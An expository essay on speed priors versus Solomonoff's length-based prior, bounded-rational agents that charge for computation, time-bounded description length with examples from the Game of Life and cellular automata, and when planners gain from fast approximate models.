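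Experiments that vary depth give different results. *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2020) found that beyond a certain depth, making a network deeper increased its error on new data. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) found a similar rise in error when width didn't grow with depth, and the best depth depended on the width.

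Even the peak with width isn't universal. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found it only after adding wrong labels to the training data, and more wrong labels made it higher. Without added errors, wider networks did better. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) also found a steady improvement with width on images of handwritten digits, once the training error was negligible.

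*Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) reports a second fall in error as a network's hidden layer grew from about 50 to 1,000 units, followed by another rise. Retraining the wide networks with a learning rate of 0.01 for 4,000 passes through the data brought their error back down. The peak therefore depends on noise in the data and on the training procedure, and it is weak evidence about a prior that averages over many programs and penalises each for its runtime.

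## Is a runtime penalty a claim about the world or an allowance for the agent's limits?

An agent is right to expect quantum computers to fail, or its world to end soon, only if slow worlds really are unlikely. Some defenders of speed priors believe they are, but the argument for this is weak. Others treat the length-based prior M as the real belief and use a speed prior as a stand-in because M is incomputable. This motive is better, but a speed prior is a poor stand-in because it keeps penalising a slow hypothesis after the agent has run it. An agent can allow for most of its limits when it decides what to do, by counting the computation each option needs against that option.

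### The Great Programmer

Schmidhuber's Great Programmer runs every computable universe because this takes a very short program, whereas a program for one particular universe usually has to specify all of that universe's noise. Computing time doesn't matter in the 1997 version, where Schmidhuber used the length-based prior and concluded only that our universe probably has a short program.

If the Programmer's resources are limited, as in the 2000 version, Schmidhuber reasons that the sensible choice is to run all universes with FAST. A Programmer searching for something else might do the same and produce us as a by-product. Our existence shows that the resources are enough to compute at least one copy of us, but we don't know how much more the Programmer can compute. Schmidhuber assumes that a Programmer is less likely to run a search the more computation it requires, and uses this to motivate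 the 1/t postulate behind the speed prior.

The first premise is that something computes all universes. Schmidhuber conceded in 2003 that nobody could currently verify or falsify it. The argument for it is that the program is short, which assumes a prior that ignores runtime. Suppose our universe has a 1,000-bit program that takes 2^400 steps, and FAST, which runs every program, is 200 bits long. M then favours running everything over running our universe alone by 800 bits. But FAST may need about 2^1401 steps to reach our universe, so S_Kt favours running our universe alone by 201 bits. S_Fast still favours running everything, by 599 bits, because it counts program length twice and FAST has a shorter program but a longer runtime. These figures leave out the bits needed to identify our universe among all the outputs. About 1,000 such bits would remove the advantage under both M and S_Fast.

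The second premise is that the Programmer has limited resources and uses them to run everything as fast as possible. No observation prompted the change from assuming unlimited resources to assuming limited ones. Schmidhuber's 1997 paper points out that creatures inside a universe don't know how many instructions one of their time steps takes. We can't infer the Programmer's limits from physics either. Schmidhuber mentions that our universe seems to allow at most 10^51 operations per second per kilogram, but accepts that the Programmer's computer might exceed this. A Programmer short of time might also run only the interesting universes, in which case a universe's computing time could matter much less than how interesting the Programmer found it.

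The last step is the 1/t postulate. Schmidhuber calls the assumption that limits of computability constrain the world's creator "rather weak". But those limits don't determine how likely a large amount of computing time is compared with a small one, and the size of the penalty depends on that.

Suppose two universes contain identical observers and have programs of equal length, but FAST first completes the observers' history in phase 100 for one universe and in phase 120 for the other. S_Kt then makes the first about a million times more probable. This makes sense if the Programmer probably stopped before phase 120. But if the Programmer reached phase 200, both universes exist. FAST restarts its programs in every phase, so it has completed the first history 101 times and the second 81 times, a difference of only about 25%. That figure depends on how the Programmer wrote FAST. If FAST also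 runs padded copies of each program, with useless bits at the end, the ratio goes back to about a million to one.

A participant in the online discussion *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance* suggests that if one simulated person takes twice as much computation as another, the one that takes less should in some sense exist twice as much. It is hard to see why, since both live through the same number of moments if the simulation finishes. The argument therefore supports a runtime penalty mainly for someone who already believes that the simulations run on a computer with limited resources, and the size of the penalty depends on a guess about those limits.

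### A stand-in that never becomes the original

Reading the penalty as an allowance for the agent's limits requires no assumption about how the world is produced. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls the speed prior more practical than Solomonoff's. Because even the speed prior wasn't practical enough, the paper uses a finite version with programs of a fixed length, and acknowledges that convergence to the full speed prior isn't guaranteed.

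A good stand-in for M should get closer to M as the agent's computer gets faster. A time-limited version of M does this, because it approaches M as the limit rises. S_Kt has no such limit, so more computing time only gives the agent a more accurate value of S_Kt, which still differs from M.

S_Kt is a mixture of time-limited versions of M, so it might suit an agent that doesn't know how long it will be able to compute. But once the time is up, the agent knows how long it had and can use the version for that limit.

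The stand-in also loses some of M's guarantees. M learns every computable source, while the known guarantee for S_Kt covers only polynomial-time sources. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that this kind of loss creates a dilemma for defenders of M, who have a standard answer to each of two objections.

Critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Defenders answer that any two versions of M stay within a constant factor of each other. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that the two versions' predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that nobody can compute M, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist.

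However, the approximations needn't converge with each other. The theorem requires the priors to agree on which events have probability zero. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it also gives positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data. A defender of M therefore can't have both guaranteed convergence and a prior that an agent can use.

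The dilemma is milder for speed priors than it sounds, but only in worlds that are fast to compute. If two machines can simulate each other with polynomial overhead, the versions of S_Kt defined on them each make at most a constant multiple of log n errors on the first n bits of a deterministic sequence that takes polynomial time to compute. Whenever their guesses differ, one of them is wrong, so they can't differ more often than the sum of the two error bounds. In slower worlds the two versions might disagree forever, so the agent has to assume that its world is fast to compute, which M doesn't require.

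### A bet that involves no computing cost

A hypothesis doesn't become less likely because it is slow for an agent to compute. A small bet illustrates the problem with using S_Kt when the agent actually believes M.

Suppose two programs fit the data so far. The slow one is 100 bits long, takes 2^30 steps and predicts that the next bit is a one. The fast one is 103 bits long, takes 2^24 steps and predicts a zero. At a billion steps a second, the slow program takes about a second and the fast one about a sixtieth of a second. The agent has run both, so it knows what each predicts. It owns a ticket that pays $100 if the next bit is a one, and someone offers to buy the ticket for $20.

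| Prior | Slow program | Fast program | Probability of a one | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 100 bits | 103 bits | 8/9 | $88.89 |
| S_Kt | 130 bits | 127 bits | 1/9 | $11.11 |

An agent using S_Kt sells the ticket, which loses it $68.89 on average if M is its real belief. Selling saves no computation, because both programs have already finished. The penalty would be the same if a friend had run the slow program for free, or if a million dollars were at stake, although an agent with limited time should be willing to compute for longer when the stakes are higher.

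If the agent keeps M's odds and charges itself a cent per second of computing, it values the ticket at $88.89 and records a computing cost of about a cent. Someone who accepts the Great Programmer argument can still defend the price of $11.11, because on that view the slow program is less likely to be running our world.

### Charging for computation in the decision

Researchers on rational choice have developed several ways of doing this. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a bounded-optimal agent as one that runs the best program available for its machine. This is the program l that maximises

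Σ p(E) · V(l, E), summed over all environments E.

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V(l, E) is the utility that results when the machine runs program l in E. A chess program that computes for too long loses on time, which lowers V but does not affect p(E).

The main example in "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It can use several procedures, each with a runtime t and an expected reward q. If the deadline is known, the best procedure is the one with the highest q that finishes in time. If each second of runtime instead reduces the reward by c, the best procedure is the one with the highest q − ct.

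The deadline may also be uncertain. In one numerical example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish in time. The deadline falls uniformly at random between 0 and 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure meets it in 30% of cases, so its expected reward when run alone is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the 5-second procedure. The agent should therefore prefer the 5-second procedure, even though it has no reason to doubt that the 7-second one gives better answers.

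An agent can also decide step by step whether to keep computing. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this approach from about 1988, following proposals by Matheson and I. J. Good twenty years earlier. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value: the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for computing, assuming the agent continues optimally. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and acts. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison to AI agents that operate graphical interfaces.

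*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. Suppose an agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If success is worth 1 and each simulation of the unknown option carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent should never run more than 247 simulations. Some other problems have no fixed maximum, because the results can keep balancing out, but the best policy still stops with probability one. The agent updates its beliefs on each simulation as it would on any other evidence, and the penalty affects only when it stops.

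*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) puts the penalty in the utility function. The agent chooses a Turing machine, and its utility depends on the machine's output and on its complexity, which can stand for runtime, memory use or how hard the machine is to find. In one example, the agent has to say whether a number is prime. A correct answer is worth 10, passing is worth 1, and taking more than 2^20 steps subtracts 10. If the agent is sure that a reliable machine will take too long, it should pass. If it thinks the machine has a two-thirds chance of finishing in time, it should run the machine, which is worth 6.7 on average. It trusts the machine's answer equally in both cases.

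Another of their examples shows that help with a computation can be valuable even when it seems to provide no relevant information. A safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret. But if it has time for only 2^20 attempts, those digits raise its chance of opening the safe from about one in a million to certainty, so they are worth nearly $1,000,000. An account of the agent's limits has to include this value, and it can do so without changing any of the agent's probabilities about the secret.

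The same approach works for games, where one player's limits can change what the others should do. Russell and Subramanian cite a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Betrayal is the only equilibrium when two unlimited players repeat the game a known number of times, but an essentially cooperative equilibrium also exists when both players are automata with fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds.

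A penalty applied to an agent's decisions can still affect its beliefs indirectly. Halpern and Pass show that if reading evidence carries a small penalty, an agent will stop once it is confident enough. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then be given the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops before reaching the part that would have changed its mind. That agent will update on the rest if somebody reads it aloud at no penalty to the agent, whereas an agent using S_Kt keeps its runtime penalty even when somebody else does the computing.

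### Who pays for the accounting?

Working out the best use of computing time also takes computing time. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects that subtracting a computation penalty C from the utility U only gives the agent a new problem, maximising U − C, that again requires a perfectly rational reasoner. If the agent also reasons about the computation needed to solve that problem, this reasoning requires further computation.

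Russell and Subramanian similarly criticise agents that try to choose the ideal sequence of computations for each decision, because that choice is often harder than the decision itself. They optimise the agent's program instead, so the agent only has to run it. This avoids the regress for the agent, but the designer still has to carry out a hard search for the program and choose p(E).

Other versions have related gaps. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), on games, assumes that players know the penalty for using each Turing machine, and acknowledges that calculating the relevant probabilities may itself take a lot of computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) adds that in practice an agent won't know how long a machine will take on a given input. In the 2011 framework, the agent can be uncertain about this but still has to find the best machine.

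Putting the penalty into the prior doesn't solve these difficulties. S_Kt takes far too long to compute, so an agent that used it would still have to decide which programs to run and when to stop.

### Can an agent believe a hypothesis it can't evaluate?

A defender of the runtime penalty can reply that such an agent has no working credence in the slow hypothesis anyway. It may nominally assign the program a probability of 8/9, but if it can't run the program, it can't test it against the data or get a prediction from it, so the number seems to have no effect on what the agent does. Neth has a related doubt about whether a physical agent could hold M as its prior at all, since such an agent seems able to represent and act on only computable probabilities.

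This is partly right, because the agent has to do something about the programs it can't run, but it doesn't have to ignore them. In the example of the $100 ticket, both programs might fit the past data while the agent can run only the fast one for the next bit. If it drops the slow program, it gives a one zero probability. If it instead reserves 8/9 of its weight for the slow program and has no idea what that program predicts, it might split that weight evenly and give a one a probability of 4/9. It would then refuse to sell the ticket for $20, so the slow program affects its decision even though the agent hasn't run it.

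An agent may also know something about a program's output without running it to completion. Halpern and Pass let their agents assign probabilities to mathematical facts they can't work out, such as whether a large number is prime, by including "impossible" states in which a prime number isn't prime. Similarly, physicists can't track every quantum amplitude of a large molecule, but they can use approximations to predict which colours of light it absorbs, and they count a successful prediction as evidence for the exact quantum theory.

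The reply also supports a different rule from the speed prior, a time limit that depends on the agent's hardware. A program of 2^60 steps takes about 37 years at a billion steps a second, but about one second at 10^18 steps a second. The agent should therefore extend its limit when it gets a faster computer. Among the hypotheses it has already run, it has no reason to believe one more than another just because that one finished sooner.

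## Why is a fast model often longer than the shortest one?

A program with little time to run has to store more of the results that a slower program could compute from a few rules. An agent that can't run the shortest accurate model within its time limit therefore often needs a longer one. But some fast models are also short, and others are short because they treat whatever takes too long to compute as noise.

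### Description length under a time limit

K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t steps. Lowering t rules out slower programs and adds no new ones, so the shortest program left is at least as long as before. K^t(x) equals the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) when time is unlimited, and is about the length of x when there is barely enough time to copy the string out.

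*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) points out that Kolmogorov's seminal paper already proposed, at its end, studying how the necessary length of a program depends on its permitted difficulty.

Suppose the best programs for some string are a 500-bit program that takes 2^60 steps, a 503-bit program that takes 2^50, and a 20,000-bit program that takes 2^20. With a limit of 2^60 steps, K^t is 500 bits. With a limit of 2^55 it is 503 bits, and with a limit of 2^30 it is 20,000.

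Charles Bennett wanted to measure how much computation it takes to produce a string from a short description, and called this the string's logical depth. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) follows Bennett through several tentative definitions. The first was the runtime of the shortest program, which is 2^60 steps in the example. But a program only three bits longer is 1,024 times faster, so this number depends too much on which program happens to be the very shortest. The version in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) therefore allows a margin of b bits:

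depth of x at margin b = the least runtime of any program for x that is at most K(x) + b bits long.

With a margin of ten bits, the depth of the string in the example is 2^50 steps.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls this computational depth. Some other authors use that name for K^t(x) − K(x), the extra program length that a time limit t requires. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) calls this difference the time-t depth. In the example, it is 19,500 bits for a limit of 2^30 steps.

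The length of a string's shortest description doesn't determine how deep the string is. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) compares a record of coin flips, a row of ones and the digits of π. The coin flips have no short description, but they are shallow because a program that contains them only has to copy them out. The row of ones is also shallow. The digits of π are deeper than either because their short program needs a noticeable amount of computation.

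### Exchanging information for work

These definitions start with an empty machine and a single correct output. Sunehag extends them to systems that already have something stored, such as a chess engine with an opening book, and to tasks with several acceptable answers. A fixed reference machine determines description lengths, but the work is counted on the system that does the task. The system may also receive extra input, such as a hint about the position.

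The least work for a task is the smallest amount of computation with which the system can succeed, given the best hint of at most λ bits. Work-bounded complexity instead fixes a work budget w and measures the length of the shortest hint with which the system succeeds within that budget. If the system just runs programs on the reference machine, has nothing stored, and must print one particular string, the work-bounded complexity is K^t.

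Sunehag's example is a search for the one n-bit string that a test accepts. A hint gives the first λ bits, and the system tries every way to complete them, which takes 2^(n−λ) tests in the worst case. For n = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion tests without a hint, about a million with a 20-bit hint, and one with all 40 bits. Each extra bit of hint halves the number of tests, so the length of the hint plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tests is always 40. Levin complexity assumes the same trade-off between length and time.

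This rate applies to blind search, and a better method might find the string much sooner. The rate is quite different for most models of interest, as the examples below show.

To compare two systems, Sunehag fixes the length of the hint, because a long enough hint could contain the answer, and measures how well each system performs at every work budget. This profile is the system's grasp of the task. One system's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every performance level the other can, using no more work. Often neither dominates. For example, one chess engine may play better with a second per move and the other with an hour.

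Sunehag calls stored information work-reducing if it lowers the least work needed, with everything else unchanged. Such information can make each attempt more likely to succeed without being a table of answers. In one example, two versions of a language model do the same work per attempt, but one succeeds 10% of the time and the other 40%. For at least a 90% chance of a correct answer, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs five.

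### The Game of Life

The Game of Life, which John Conway announced in 1970, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same local rule. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The whole rule fits in 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of living neighbours.

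Simulating the game step by step is slow. A board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells takes a million updates per step, so 1,000 steps take a billion.

Most of this work is repeated, because empty regions and common shapes recur. *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (Gosper, 1984) presented an algorithm, now known as Hashlife, that does each piece of work only once. It builds the board from square blocks, each made of four smaller blocks, and stores each distinct block only once. An empty board about 4.3 billion cells wide needs only 33 blocks, one of each size.

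Each block can also store the future state of its center. Influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so a block of 16 by 16 cells fully determines its central 8 by 8 cells four steps later. Hashlife computes this result from smaller blocks and saves it. When the same block appears again, anywhere on the board and at any time, the program looks up the result. Larger blocks let it skip more steps at once, so the simulation keeps accelerating on a repetitive pattern. Gosper ran one pattern for several million steps at a speed that doubled every two or three minutes.

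In a 2006 article for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Tomas Rokicki ran a pattern called the breeder for a trillion steps in less than a second. It ended with about 1.3 × 10^21 living cells, all computed exactly. On most patterns, the program starts out slower than an ordinary program because it has to fill its cache, but then becomes much faster.

The tradeoff between length and speed applies even to Hashlife, whose core fits on a page and which is enormously faster than stepwise simulation. Hashlife needs time to fill its store of computed results. Suppose this takes an hour for some pattern, after which the program can answer any question about the pattern within a second. An agent with two hours can use the short program, which builds the store as it runs, but an agent with only a second needs a model that already includes the filled store, which may add gigabytes to the model's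 length.

### A vocabulary of objects

People who watch the Game of Life soon stop looking at single cells. A block of four living cells never changes, which makes it a "still life". A glider is a group of five living cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To predict where an undisturbed glider will be after 1,000 steps, we can just add 250 to each coordinate.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that an observer without the time to apply the rule over and over has to predict by recognising the objects on the starting board and knowing how fast each kind moves and what happens when they collide. A program that does all this is longer than the rule.

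To estimate roughly how much longer a fast model can be, suppose it covers 20 kinds of object, each pair can collide in ten ways, and each outcome takes 40 bits to describe. There are 210 pairs, counting pairs of the same kind, so the collisions alone take 84,000 bits, compared with 18 bits for the rule.

On a board of a million cells with 50 objects and 100 collisions over 1,000 steps, the model has to scan the board once to find the objects and then, after each collision, check 1,225 pairs of objects to find the next collision. That takes about 1.1 million operations instead of a billion, roughly 900 times fewer.

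Under S_Kt, this speedup offsets only about ten bits of program length, so the prior overwhelmingly favours the 18-bit rule, which generates the board. But an agent that can run only two million operations can't use the rule to predict the board. It can use the vocabulary, but whether that improves its decisions depends on how often the vocabulary fails.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, observes that in the Game of Life the rule for cells has no exceptions, while every generalisation about gliders needs a condition such as "provided nothing gets in the way". A stray piece of debris can destroy a glider, and a model without that collision in its table will be wrong from then on. An observer who tracks objects instead of cells accepts this risk because it takes much less computation.

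Dennett's most extreme case is a huge pattern in the Game of Life that works as a computer and plays chess. One could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps, or by assuming that it plays chess well and looking for the best move. The second method might fail, but a person can do it in their head. Dennett concludes that each observer decides how much error to accept in exchange for simplicity, and that two observers may reasonably choose differently.

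Dennett also argues that the objects are real because they make the description shorter. He means the description of the board, which takes a million bits as a list of a million cells but only 1,500 as a list of 50 objects at 30 bits each. The calculation above is about the description of the laws, which the vocabulary of objects makes longer. With unlimited time, the vocabulary is unnecessary for the laws, because the 18-bit rule already implies everything that gliders do.

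### Endgame tables and other exchange rates

Chess endgames with only a few pieces left show the same trade-off. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine whether each position is won, lost or drawn. Working out the result from the rules can take a long search, so chess engines use endgame tables that list it for every such position. Sunehag treats building the table and consulting it as separate tasks, since building it takes a great deal of work and consulting it takes very little. A neural network trained on the values that an engine's search gives to moves is an approximate version of such a table. It can play strongly without searching, because its weights contain much of what the search would have found.

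Using a lookup table can make a model faster but much longer. In *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, Natal and Al-saadi (2024) study Rule 30, which updates a single row of cells. Each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours, so the rule is a table with eight entries. The patterns are too chaotic for Hashlife to work well, but combining the rule with itself gives a 32-entry table that determines a cell's state two steps later from five cells. A table that jumps k steps needs 2^(2k+1) entries.

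A simulation that jumps 27 steps at a time has to compute only one row in 27, but it needs a table of 4.5 petabytes, or about 3.6 × 10^16 bits. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that, including the time to build the table, this method would overtake a well-optimised ordinary program after about 60 years. The table has 2^55 entries and reduces the work by a factor of 27, whereas only 55 extra bits would have reduced the work of the blind search by a factor of 2^55.

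At the other extreme, some fast programs are about as short as the slow ones, so a tighter time limit adds almost nothing to the length. Sunehag's example is Rule 102, in which each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. After two steps, the right neighbour has been added twice, so it cancels out, leaving the sum of the original cell and the one two places to its right. The cells in between also cancel at every later power of two, so a cell's state after 1,024 steps is the sum of two starting cells 1,024 places apart. Simulating every step takes 524,800 cell updates, while the shortcut takes one addition, plus the time to move along the row to the second cell.

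Sunehag proves that a finite search can find a shortcut routine for a fixed set of practice tasks. The search scores every candidate routine by the total number of steps the tasks take with it, plus a penalty for each bit needed to store it. If the tasks take a million steps without any routine and the penalty is 100 steps per bit, the search can skip routines longer than 10,000 bits, and it will keep a 500-bit routine only if that saves at least 50,000 steps. The score excludes the work of the search itself, which can be enormous. A routine that helps on the practice tasks may also be useless on later ones.

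### What a limited observer can learn from data

So far the models have mostly had to get everything right. A model that gives probabilities has another option when time is short, which is to predict less. Finzi and colleagues measure both effects. They consider every program P that can compute the probability of a dataset X, and draw samples from the same distribution, within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises

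|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that time limit can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random.

Tightening the time limit can only increase the sum, for the same reason it can only increase K^t. But either term can rise or fall, so the best fast model may be shorter than the best slow one.

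The clearest example is a secure pseudorandom generator that turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the output contains only 256 bits of uncertainty. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, such output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. The best model for the limited observer is therefore about as short as one that treats the bits as coin flips. Levin complexity doesn't measure how hard the output is for this observer to predict, because the seed and the generator together form a short, fast program for it.

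The researchers also trained language models to predict cellular automata. Each example was a row of 64 random cells, and the model had to give the row after 48 steps. Three rules that are equally short gave three different results:

| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly reached near-perfect predictions | low | low |
| 30 | made no progress | low | high |
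| 54 | kept improving slowly | high | medium |

Rule 54 produces moving and colliding objects, much as the Game of Life does. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted its final row directly with networks that first worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct networks did better, and they contained more and more information as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell sharply. The step-by-step networks had probably learned the short rule and now had enough computation to run it, while the direct networks had been accumulating facts about objects.

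This is the best experimental evidence here that limited computation can make the best model longer. The theory is weaker, because Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life behaves this way. Their general theorem assumes one-way functions and shows only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data. For a trillion bits of data, that is about 40 bits, up to a constant factor. The measurements also depend on how one estimates the information in a trained network. The simpler of their two methods usually gives a figure several times larger than the more rigorous one, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

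The order of the data also affects how hard they are to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. An observer with unlimited computation would learn the same amount from both orders. Putting the position first makes prediction harder because the network has to infer how the game reached it. At larger compute budgets, this order gave higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

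For real data, agents seem to be far from having enough computation to use the short rule. Among text, chess games and images, measured with networks of up to 160 million parameters, text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable pixel detail. Finzi and colleagues also used published measurements of how language models improve to calculate how epiplexity should grow with computation. While computation is scarce, ten times as much of it should increase the information in the best model by about 55%. They accept that a simulation of basic physics might describe all these data with a much shorter program, but expect it to need more computation than any physical observer could have. For an agent that can't run such a program, a bigger computer makes the best usable model longer, because the agent can predict details that it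 previously had to treat as noise.

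## When does a planner do better with a fast approximate model?

A planner does better with a fast approximate model when the extra simulations it can run remove more error than the model's inaccuracy adds. This is most likely when time is short and the options differ by clearly more than the model's error. With enough time, an exact model gives better estimates, because running more simulations can't correct the approximate model's mistakes.

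### Model error and search error

Suppose an agent compares actions by simulating what would follow each one and averaging the rewards. Model error is the difference between the true average and the average the model would give after infinitely many simulations. Search error comes from running too few simulations, so that chance affects the average, or from stopping each one too early and missing later rewards. Running more simulations reduces search error but doesn't change model error. Running longer ones also reduces search error, but it can increase model error because the model's mistakes accumulate.

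*Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) makes a similar split for robots that plan with camera images. A large neural network predicts what the camera would see from each position, and a smaller network does this faster but less accurately. The error in the planner's estimate of an action's value has three sources: using the smaller network, representing the robot's uncertainty about its position with a limited number of samples, and the planning algorithm. More computation can reduce the last two but not the first.

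Lev-Yehudi and colleagues bound the first part by multiplying the expected discrepancy between the networks at each future step by the most reward the robot could still earn, then summing the results. The discrepancy runs from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, for predictions that don't overlap. With ten steps left, a reward of at most 1 per step and a discrepancy of 0.01 throughout, the bound is 0.01 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 0.55. With 100 steps left it is 50.5, about half of everything the robot could earn. The robot can measure the discrepancies at sample positions in advance, so it never has to run the large network while planning.

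### A choice between two actions

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions and divides its simulated runs equally between them. Each action's simulated returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. A run takes one second with the exact model and one millisecond with the fast model, but the fast model biases the estimated difference between the actions' mean returns by up to 0.02.

In 100 seconds, the exact model can simulate each action 50 times, which gives the estimated difference a standard error of 0.1. The fast model can simulate each action 50,000 times, which reduces the standard error to about 0.003. If one action is better by 0.05, an agent using the exact model chooses the wrong one about 31% of the time. An agent using the fast model almost never does, because even in the worst case the difference under that model is 0.03, more than nine standard errors.

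The table shows how this changes with the time available. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, which combines model error and search error. The figures for the fast model are for the worst case.

| Time | Typical error, exact | Typical error, fast | Wrong choice, exact | Wrong choice, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.316 | 0.022 | 44% | 0.1% |
| 100 seconds | 0.100 | 0.020 | 31% | almost never |
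| 2,500 seconds | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.6% | almost never |
| 10,000 seconds | 0.010 | 0.020 | almost never | almost never |

By mean squared error, the exact model overtakes the fast one at about 2,500 seconds, or 42 minutes. In general, let σ be the standard deviation of the returns, b the fast model's error, and c the time per run. With a budget of B seconds, the mean squared error is 4σ²c/B for the exact model and b² + 4σ²c/B for the fast one, each with its own c. The fast model therefore gives the better estimate as long as

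B < 4σ²(c_exact − c_fast) / b².

Halving the fast model's error delays the crossover fourfold, to about 10,000 seconds. Making the fast model faster hardly matters, because even one that took no time would lose its advantage at 2,500 seconds. On a computer ten times as fast, the crossover would come at 250 seconds.

A better estimate doesn't always lead to a better choice. When the true gap between the actions is 0.05, the fast model picks the right one more reliably at every budget, even when the exact model has the lower mean squared error, because an error of 0.02 is too small to reverse the order of the actions. The same holds for any gap above about 0.021.

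If the gap is below 0.02, the fast model can rank the worse action higher, and more simulations then only make the agent more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the true gap is 0.01 and the fast model reverses it. After 100 seconds, the agent chooses wrongly 99.9% of the time with the fast model and 46% of the time with the exact one. But the wrong action is only 0.01 worse, and the agent would need about seven and a half hours with the exact model to choose correctly 95% of the time.

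An agent usually doesn't know the gap in advance, but it could try to limit its worst-case expected loss, where expected loss is the gap multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. By this standard, it should switch to the exact model after only about 130 seconds. The best time to switch therefore depends on what the agent wants from the estimate as well as on the two models.

The agent can also combine the models by running both with the same random numbers, estimating the fast model's error from the differences, and subtracting that error from the average of many fast runs. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the agent spends 90 of its 100 seconds on these paired runs and the rest on fast runs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.015 and no model error. This is better than using either model alone, but it works only if chance events affect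 both models in similar ways.

### Why S_Kt rejects the better planning model

If the fast model is also 9,000 bits longer than the exact one, S_Kt favours the exact model by about 8,990 bits before any data come in, because running a thousand times faster offsets only about ten bits of the extra length. The fast model would have to run 2^9000 times as fast to offset all of it. S_Fast counts the extra length twice, so it favours the exact model by about 17,990 bits.

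For the planner, 9,000 bits is a negligible amount of storage, about a kilobyte. The thousandfold speedup reduces the random error in its estimates by a factor of about 32. The two valuations differ so much because Levin complexity measures how long a blind search would take to find a program. An agent that has learned a model from data, or received it from an engineer, can run it repeatedly without searching for it again.

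S_Kt also weighs program length against computation time in the same way for every deadline, but the planner's preference depends on how much time it has. If the fast model were only five bits longer, S_Kt would initially favour it by five bits, even for an agent with a week to plan. After a week of simulation, the exact model's typical error would be about 0.001, compared with up to 0.02 for the fast one.

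An agent can plan with a different model from the one it uses to update its beliefs. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues' robot uses a large network to update its beliefs about where it is and a small one to predict what it might see later. Speed matters much more for planning because planning involves a great many imagined images, while each update involves only one real image.

An agent that keeps the exact model as its belief can also use the fast one more safely, because it can compare the two in advance. For example, it might learn that the fast model's estimates may be wrong by 0.02. If the fast model then shows a gap of 0.01 between two actions, the agent knows that more fast simulations won't settle which is better. An agent that believed the fast model would have no reason to doubt the result.

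### How far ahead to plan

An agent can also reduce the computation needed for planning by looking less far ahead. Planners often use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step of delay. This gives a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent that cares about rewards 100 steps away can still plan with a smaller γ.

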